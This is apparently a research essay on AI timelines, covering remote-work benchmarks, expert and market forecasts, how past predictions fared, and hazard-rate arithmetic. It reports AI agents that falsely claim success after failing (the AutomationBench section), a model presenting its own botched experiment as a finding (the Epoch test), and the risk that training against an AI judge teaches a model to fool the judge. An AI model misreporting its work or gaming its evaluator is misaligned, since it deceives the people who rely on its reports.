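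Lifland and colleagues expect AI to master other cognitive work soon after AI research. They give TED-AI at least a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI could hardly arrive before a SAR, so if a SAR arrives in 2027, their forecast implies at least a 35 percent chance that AI will master virtually all other cognitive work by the end of that year.

### From AI research to everything else

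People who expect AI to automate remote jobs soon after it automates coding and research see whatever AI still lacks as one more research problem, which a SAR could work through very quickly. Today, an AI company can make a model better at drafting contracts by hiring lawyers to write practice tasks and mark the answers. A SAR could write many of those tasks itself, build simulated offices for models to practise in, and look for training methods that need fewer examples. Remote jobs also share most of their tools, so a model that learns to handle spreadsheets, email and a web browser for one job can use them in the next.

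The AI Futures Model assumes that skill in coding and research carries over to remote jobs. Tadepalli calls this a key assumption, and points out that METR's report, which covers only AI research, doesn't test it. A SAR can't easily write practice tasks for a job if nobody has recorded how people do it. It also can't mark the answers if even experts need months to tell good work from bad. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

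He is right about what METR's report covers. But there is other evidence, because several groups now test AI on remote work directly.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover. Another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

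*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent successfully completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. Fable 5 still produced plenty of poor work. For example, its ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 was asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed.

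Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the 2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

Any extrapolation depends heavily on how much of the improvement came from better conditions. Going from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in eight months means that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) doubled about every 2.8 months. If that continued, AI would pass half the projects in early 2027 and 90 percent in autumn 2027, which would fit the earliest forecasts. If better conditions accounted for half of those doublings, the dates would be late summer 2027 and early 2029. Two data points are too few for a reliable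 forecast, but they show that a low score is compatible with early dates.

The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models' work, about 3 percent of which people had accepted. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. Checking a 3D model properly means opening it in the right program and looking around, and AI is still weak at that.

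This supports the idea of a bottleneck, because a company that trained a model against such a judge would partly be teaching it to fool the judge. However, reinforcement learning mostly requires telling which of several attempts is better, and the judge ranked the models nearly as people did. It's unclear how much this agreement weakens the case for a bottleneck, because ranking models by their average over hundreds of projects is much easier than choosing between two attempts at a single project, such as a bathroom.

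### Why GDPval gives such different numbers

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the RLI and 84.9 percent on GDPval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Both scores are the percentage of tasks on which people judged the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's.

For GDPval, experts wrote 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI chose well-paid occupations in which at least 60 percent of the work is not physical, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote from a spreadsheet. In another, a government service representative answers a question about a retirement savings plan. Experts compare the AI's document with one by a professional and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

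Brand and Burnham compare both tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Typical output | Average human time | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Images, video, audio, 3D models | 29 hours | People, against a freelancer's work | 4% | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
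| APEX-Agents | Short written answers | 2 hours | AI, against a list of required facts | 30% | |

Brand and Burnham say AI scores low on RLI partly because the projects are long. The Center's later results cast doubt on this, since AI did no worse on the projects that had taken freelancers longest. So do the results on APEX-Agents, where AI scores much lower than on GDPval even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks.

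The kind of work seems to matter more. AI has had far more practice producing text and spreadsheets than animating logos or arranging songs for particular instruments, and it often can't see or hear what is wrong with the result. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to find what it needs among files from unrelated clients and projects, while GDPval supplies only the necessary files. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, so AI's low score on it is partly deliberate.

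GDPval probably overstates AI's abilities somewhat. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of its tasks require a forecast or analysis as of a date now in the past, so a model with web access can look up what happened. They also couldn't tell whether the experts judged as paying customers would or were swayed by appearance. The RLI probably understates how much remote work AI can do, because it includes few of the office tasks that make up most remote jobs. Neither score is the share of remote work that AI can do, and averaging them would be a mistake.

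It is hard to say how the newest models compare with professionals on GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports other tests of professional work instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor. But it uses an AI judge to rank models only against one another, not against people.

### Tests that are closer to a whole job

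Freelance projects and GDPval tasks come with everything the worker needs to know, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 tasks.

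*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. A manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one case, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who made that mistake without noticing would do more harm than good, because a colleague would believe the analysis and then have to redo it.

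In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that those two newer models also fell short of the standard. These scores slightly understate progress, though, because the test leaves out some work that AI can already do. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

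ORGWorld is a simulation of nine-hour workdays in which an AI has to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models tested were below 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). This wide gap suggests that a model's score can jump once it is reliable enough to get through a day, so last year's failures are a poor guide to next year's. However, the benchmark tests only how models handle the unexpected events its designers thought to include.

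AutomationBench covers a narrower set of office tasks, those that involve several business applications, such as updating a customer's record and notifying the right person. An agent passes only if everything ends up as it should. When agents failed, they usually reported success anyway. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis in which this happened in 72 percent of the failures by a version of Opus and 84 percent of those by GPT-5.4. An employer can use an assistant that often fails if it reports its failures, but otherwise has to check all its work.

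### A fixed delay or slower progress

The length of the wait depends on whether AI improves as quickly in other fields as in coding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, AI could do tasks of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and the length was doubling every two to six months. When AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, its horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

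A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind coding and would stay that far behind. The equivalent measure for Tesla's driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. At that rate, a 50-fold improvement would take more than nine years, and coding would keep moving further ahead.

METR warned that it had data on very few fields where AI has short time horizons, and couldn't tell whether those fields would catch up or stall. Computer use has since caught up quickly. The OSWorld benchmark consists of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds and that they complete about 73 percent of the time. AI completed a little over 40 percent when *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why AI hadn't automated even short tasks, was written. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 percent on a revised version of the benchmark. OpenAI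 now reports results on OSWorld 2.0, where Astra spends about 40 minutes on each task.

OpenAI's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, allow a rough comparison of recent progress across fields.

| Field and test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% |
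| Data science (OpenAI's internal tasks) | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Design (OpenAI's internal tasks) | 47.4% | 50.0% |

Percentage points on different tests aren't equivalent, but performance on office workflows clearly improved along with coding. The odds of completing a workflow rose about 3.2-fold, compared with 2.3-fold for the coding test, while performance on design barely changed.

These gains are weaker evidence that coding skill carries over by itself, because OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional settings. A SAR might develop such training very quickly for office software but much more slowly for work where the right answer is a matter of taste.

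*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly attributes the lead in software to four conditions that help AI agents, which software happens to meet and other fields meet to different degrees. According to the paper, progress in making 3D content depends on environments that return accurate feedback and on more data about the steps involved.

For computer tasks with a definite result, a fixed delay fits the evidence better than slower progress. There is much less evidence about judgement, and it looks less encouraging. METR also pointed out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in any of its benchmarks. Much of management is remote work, though nursing isn't.

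### A bookkeeper's month

Bookkeeping looks like an easy remote job to automate. The table lists some of the tasks a bookkeeper at a small firm might do in a month.

| Task | Automatic check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match bank payments to the accounts | The balances agree to the cent | A payment credited to the wrong customer |
| Enter suppliers' invoices | Totals match the orders | Whether this firm treats a laptop repair as equipment or maintenance |
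| File the payroll tax return | The software rejects inconsistent entries | Whether a contractor should have been on the payroll |
| Chase late payers | The money arrives, perhaps weeks later | Whether the owner would rather wait than annoy a big customer |
| Explain an odd expense | None | The answer, which only a colleague in sales knows |
| Advise on whether the firm can afford to hire | None for months | Whether next year's orders will come in |

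An AI company could train a model on the first three tasks by inventing thousands of firms whose correct accounts it already knows. Suppose those tasks take 24 hours of a bookkeeper's 40-hour week. If AI did them perfectly, each firm would still need a person for the other 16 hours, so two bookkeepers could serve five firms. Three out of five bookkeepers would lose their jobs even though AI could do only part of the work.

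Much of what remains depends on knowing the firm, which takes continual learning. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that AI learns from experience in this way, based on a test of whether models improved at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Two months later Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar environments. That is a remarkable result, but working out a new game in one sitting is more like a bookkeeper's first morning at a firm than like getting to know the firm over six months.

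An AI that read all the firm's records could probably work out how the firm classifies laptop repairs. If nobody wrote down the reason for the odd expense, the AI couldn't find it there, but it could ask the colleague in sales. It would still have to recognize when to ask, and agents that report success after failing are bad at recognizing this.

Judgement may be the last part of remote work that AI automates. The management professor Ethan Mollick wrote in November that Anthropic's newest models were "almost" AGI, meaning AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) explicitly excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He also says the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. That will also make them harder to train away.

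### What employment figures can show

If AI could already do most remote jobs, the effect would eventually show up in employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 broad indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May seven of them showed no evidence that it was. This is good evidence that AI hadn't yet transformed the economy, but it reveals little about what today's models can do, or what models will do a year from now. The best published score on the RLI before the July results was about 4 percent, so there was no reason to expect freelance jobs to be disappearing in May.

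Broad figures can also hide large changes for particular groups. Early-career workers made up 7.4 percent of employment in the lab's sample in November 2022. If AI eliminated a tenth of their jobs, total employment would fall by about 0.7 percent, which an ordinary change in the economy could easily mask.

The lab gets a more useful result by separating occupations by how people use AI. Employment trends correlate with using AI to automate tasks, but not with using it to assist workers. This would be expected if AI were replacing some labour, but it could also happen if firms that were already cutting staff turned to automation to cope. The correlation therefore doesn't show that AI could do the lost jobs well.

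Employment figures can also mislead by hiding automation. Epoch AI handed part of its chart-making to AI, yet that same October it was advertising jobs in research, design, product and media. Demand for charts may have grown, or the designers may have had plenty of other work.

Labour statistics would give little warning if the step from SAR to TED-AI took only a few months, because firms would need time to adopt the systems and statisticians would need more time to publish the effects. Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls, since a client can switch to AI on the next project without dismissing anyone. If AI is the cause, prices and postings should fall first for the kinds of project that AI now passes on the RLI, and stay steady for those it still fails.

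## What panels, surveys and markets forecast, and how past forecasts fared

Large surveys of experts give much later dates for AGI than most of the forecasters described so far. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected AGI in 2050. In November the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Part of that 22-year gap is real disagreement, but part comes from who answered, how the question was worded, and what had happened by the time they answered.

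### Who answers, and what they are asked

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the LEAP panel every month. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have an excellent record at predicting geopolitical events, and members of the public.

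The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition requires slightly less skill than TED-AI, but it allows no exceptions among occupations, so falling short in a single one would delay AGI.

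Panelists gave a median probability of 80 percent that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and AGI doesn't become more likely than not until about 2057. These figures are rough, because they combine medians that may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

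The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered the survey by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. AI Impacts ran another survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, as Todd reports.

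Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines AGI by a list of tests rather than by the ability to do every job. Its stricter AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and be able to assemble a model car. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about 2030. They put the central estimates of prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, in the 2030s.

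| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every possible task | 2047 |
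| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 2054 |
| Readers of the AI Digest | around January 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | by early 2026 | One system passes a list of tests | about 2030 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |

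### How much of the spread comes from wording and timing

In October 2023, the AI researchers' median date shifted by 69 years when the milestone changed. Sarma and colleagues say that even with the same definition, asking the question differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

Survey results also depend on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts asks each researcher for three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance within some number of years. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

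*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out a mistake in how LEAP's report described another question. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", but the report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30, even if they think there is no chance of rapid progress. In the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct its description of the figure. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it also depends on what the panel will agree on, and the panel could reach agreement some time after the system exists.

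Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people, mostly its own followers, nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the AI Digest's respondents as mostly junior. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They may have known the trends better than the average researcher, or followed the AI Digest because they already expected AGI soon.

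Forecasts also change quickly after major news. AI Impacts' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey and 2059 in its next, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). It then fell to 2047 in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. LEAP's members gave their 2050 date four months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem and six months before METR's report on Anthropic, whereas Sentinel's date came after both. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with Sentinel's 2028 therefore partly means comparing a forecast made in spring with one made in November.

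Expert surveys have moved less over a longer period than one might expect. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts already gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. LEAP's date is no earlier, though its definition may be stricter.

Better questions would remove only some of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, even though they all answer the same questions at the same time. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

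### Todd's review of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could also compare his own answers with those of experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Question | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Mostly lower scores than Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
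| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | Well below Todd's figure | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent reliability | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
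| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |

Todd chose numbers between the old trend and the faster one, and he also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess too low.

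The forecasts about the economy were better. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. This success is important because forecasters who predicted fast change everywhere could have avoided underestimating benchmark progress, but they would have been wrong about jobs.

Todd assessed his own forecasts, although he reports his mistakes openly. He counts five formal forecasts. In three cases the outcome fell within his range, and in the other two progress was much faster than he predicted. The timing of the review also matters, because several of the questions concern the end of 2026. By October AI had already passed some forecasts, which showed they were too low, but no one can show that a forecast for December is too high until December. Todd's revenue forecast may be too high, since revenue would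 have to more than double in five months, from $100 billion in July to $225 billion (though his figure may cover more companies). A review in January 2027 will probably find more overestimates than this one did.

The claim that almost everyone underestimated progress also has a notable exception. The AI Digest's respondents predicted at around the start of 2025 that AI would score 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best score was 40.7 percent. On five benchmarks related to AI research, Epoch AI found that they were nearly right about two, too low about two and too high about one:

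| Benchmark | Score when they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These figures make forecasting look slightly harder than it was, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent by the time many people answered. Still, a large group of people who followed AI closely predicted a year of fast progress quite accurately.

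They did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated even though they expected AI to transform the world within a few years. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error, because actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6 percent did.

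### The surprise in mathematics

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review was about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The researchers' median date was about 29 years away, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after they gave it. Todd had put the chance of something like this by December 2027 at 7 percent, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

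LEAP's experts did better than the AI researchers on a similar question, though the experts' question was easier to satisfy. Murphy and colleagues report a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6 percent a year. Some events that a good forecaster gives a 6 percent chance should happen, so this result alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. But results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all exceeded most forecasts in the same period, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

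Those four misses are closely related, however. All involve mathematics or programming, where a computer can usually check the answer, and the same advance in reinforcement learning contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* contains unusually many checkable predictions, and people have scored them in at least three ways. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025) found that the scenario's predictions for August had come true about a month late. The predicted scores were 65 percent on OSWorld and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62 and 82 percent at the end of September.

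Readers disputed this in the comments. Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 percent on SWE-bench by making several attempts at once and choosing among them, and its OSWorld score came from a revised version of the test. One commenter calculated that progress on SWE-bench was about a third slower than predicted, even counting the 82 percent. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves in February 2026, they used a stricter figure of 74.5 percent for mid-2025, which meant the forecast had clearly missed, not just narrowly.

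Their overall estimate of 65 percent of the predicted pace gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Some predictions were much too fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but this happened in October. Revenue has been ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. By August, the authors estimated that the world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario.

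The prediction about AI's contribution to research matters most for the rest of the scenario and is also the hardest to score. The authors estimated that AI's contribution was behind the scenario in February and five months ahead of it in November. Some of that change reflects real progress, and some reflects METR's access to information that the authors didn't have in February.

Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has moved his dates in both directions. His median for AGI or the start of an intelligence explosion was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. It moved later, to the end of 2029 that August and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median for the Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 that August. The two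 milestones differ, but the direction of his revisions clearly reversed within a few months.

Frequent revisions are reasonable when the evidence has changed, but they also mean that new evidence could move the latest dates again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put an 80 percent chance on the Automated Coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

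So far, events have tested only the less controversial part of the scenario. One doubter wrote in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* that they did not expect technical progress to differ much from the scenario until the start of 2027, when AI is supposed to begin taking over AI research. A good score for 2025 and 2026 therefore does not show that the doubter is wrong.

### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have mostly been too early. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and suggests that when they said something would happen within six months, a good guess was 6 to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had settled five public predictions about AI and found that only one, a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Its four misses include three by company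 leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger records a miss once the deadline passes, whereas Todd asks how long the predicted event took to happen. According to Narayanan, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies by September 2026, so for those companies Amodei's prediction came true less than a year late. Musk's prediction is still overdue. The Ledger also covers what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what these people say.

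In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If Todd's rule held for forecasts that long, five years would mean 5 to 15, or 2030 to 2040. But it may not hold, because a company's leaders can see what they will release in the next six months and have no such advantage over five years. Predicting an early date also helps them raise money.

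### Cotra's estimate from 2020

Cotra's 2020 forecast is one of the few from a detailed model that is old enough to judge. It was about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra considered several guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system. They ranged from roughly what a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to everything animals' nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then estimated when a company could afford each amount as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. After weighing the possibilities, she arrived at a median of about 2050.

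Nobody can yet say which of her guesses about the compute requirement was best, but the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed now looks much too slow. She expected better methods to halve the compute needed about every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold in a decade, while a threefold improvement each year, which is closer to current estimates, cuts it nearly 60,000-fold. An error that large can move a forecast date by many years even if the rest of the model is sound.

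In 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. By late 2023, she expected AI to be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs by about 2036. She finished third of 421 in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but then underestimated how fast time horizons would grow in 2026. Her record suggests that people who are good at forecasting one year ahead can still miss a change of pace, and that models like hers need regular updates to their inputs.

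### What the record says about later dates

Underestimating benchmark scores for 18 months doesn't show that a forecast of AGI in 2050 is too late. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what jobs require. Epoch AI gives Erdil as an example. He and Lifland have disagreed less about how fast scores will rise than about how well they measure progress toward AGI.

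In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people with later dates. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate overall, by a margin that could easily be chance, so there was no reason, after one year of results, to trust either group's date for AGI over the other's. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

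LEAP's time-horizon forecasts are harder to excuse because they come from the same survey as its AGI date. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. They also expected the longest such task to take between 3 and 4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week. If the 80 percent horizon is still about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, AI can already complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability.

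How far this should move the panel's date for AGI depends on why the experts chose 2050. Suppose an expert gave both median answers, 2030 for eight-hour tasks and 2050 for AGI. If the expert allowed those 20 years for things that software tests don't measure, such as judgement and learning on the job, reaching eight-hour tasks in late 2026 brings AGI forward only to about 2046. If the expert instead thought that AI was advancing slowly in general, AI has made four years of the expert's expected progress in about half a year. At eight times the expected speed, the progress expected between 2026 and 2050 takes three years, and AGI arrives in 2029.

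LEAP's members have changed their forecasts only a little so far. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

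## How doubt about continued progress changes the probabilities

Someone who doubts that AI will keep improving this fast still has to decide how much the doubt should lower the chance of AGI in 2028, and how much in 2033. Forecasters can do this with hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability that AI reaches a milestone in a given year if it has not done so before. The rates *h* for successive years combine as follows:

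P(AGI by the end of year n) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the hazard rate for AGI is 20 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, then falls to 5 percent because companies can no longer expand compute and staff so quickly. The chance of no AGI in the first three years is 0.8³ = 51 percent, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 49 percent. The cumulative chance then rises slowly, passing 50 percent in mid-2030 (the median date) and reaching 62 percent by the end of 2035. If the hazard rate stayed at 20 percent, the cumulative chance would reach 87 percent by then.

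Expecting a slowdown hardly changes the median in this case, which would be February 2030 without one. But it nearly triples the chance that there will still be no AGI at the end of 2035, from 13 to 38 percent. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption of the slowdown case.

| Early rate | Later rate | Later rate starts | AGI by end of 2029 | Median | AGI by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
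| 20% | 5% | 2030 | 49% | mid-2030 | 62% |
| 20% | no slowdown | – | 49% | February 2030 | 87% |
| 20% | 10% | 2030 | 49% | March 2030 | 73% |
| 25% | 5% | 2030 | 58% | May 2029 | 69% |
| 15% | 5% | 2030 | 39% | start of 2034 | 55% |
| 20% | 5% | 2029 | 39% | October 2033 | 55% |

### Why medians swing by years

Cutting the early rate from 20 to 15 percent delays the median by three and a half years but lowers the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 by only about 7 points. The median moves so far because the cumulative probability is rising slowly when it reaches 50 percent. At that point, a 5 percent hazard rate applies to the remaining half of the probability, adding only about 2.5 points a year, so making up 10 points lost in the early years takes about four more years. At a 20 percent rate, it would take about one.

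It doesn't take much evidence to justify lowering the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 from 49 to 39 percent. The evidence only has to be about 1.5 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as if it will. A disappointing model release might be enough.

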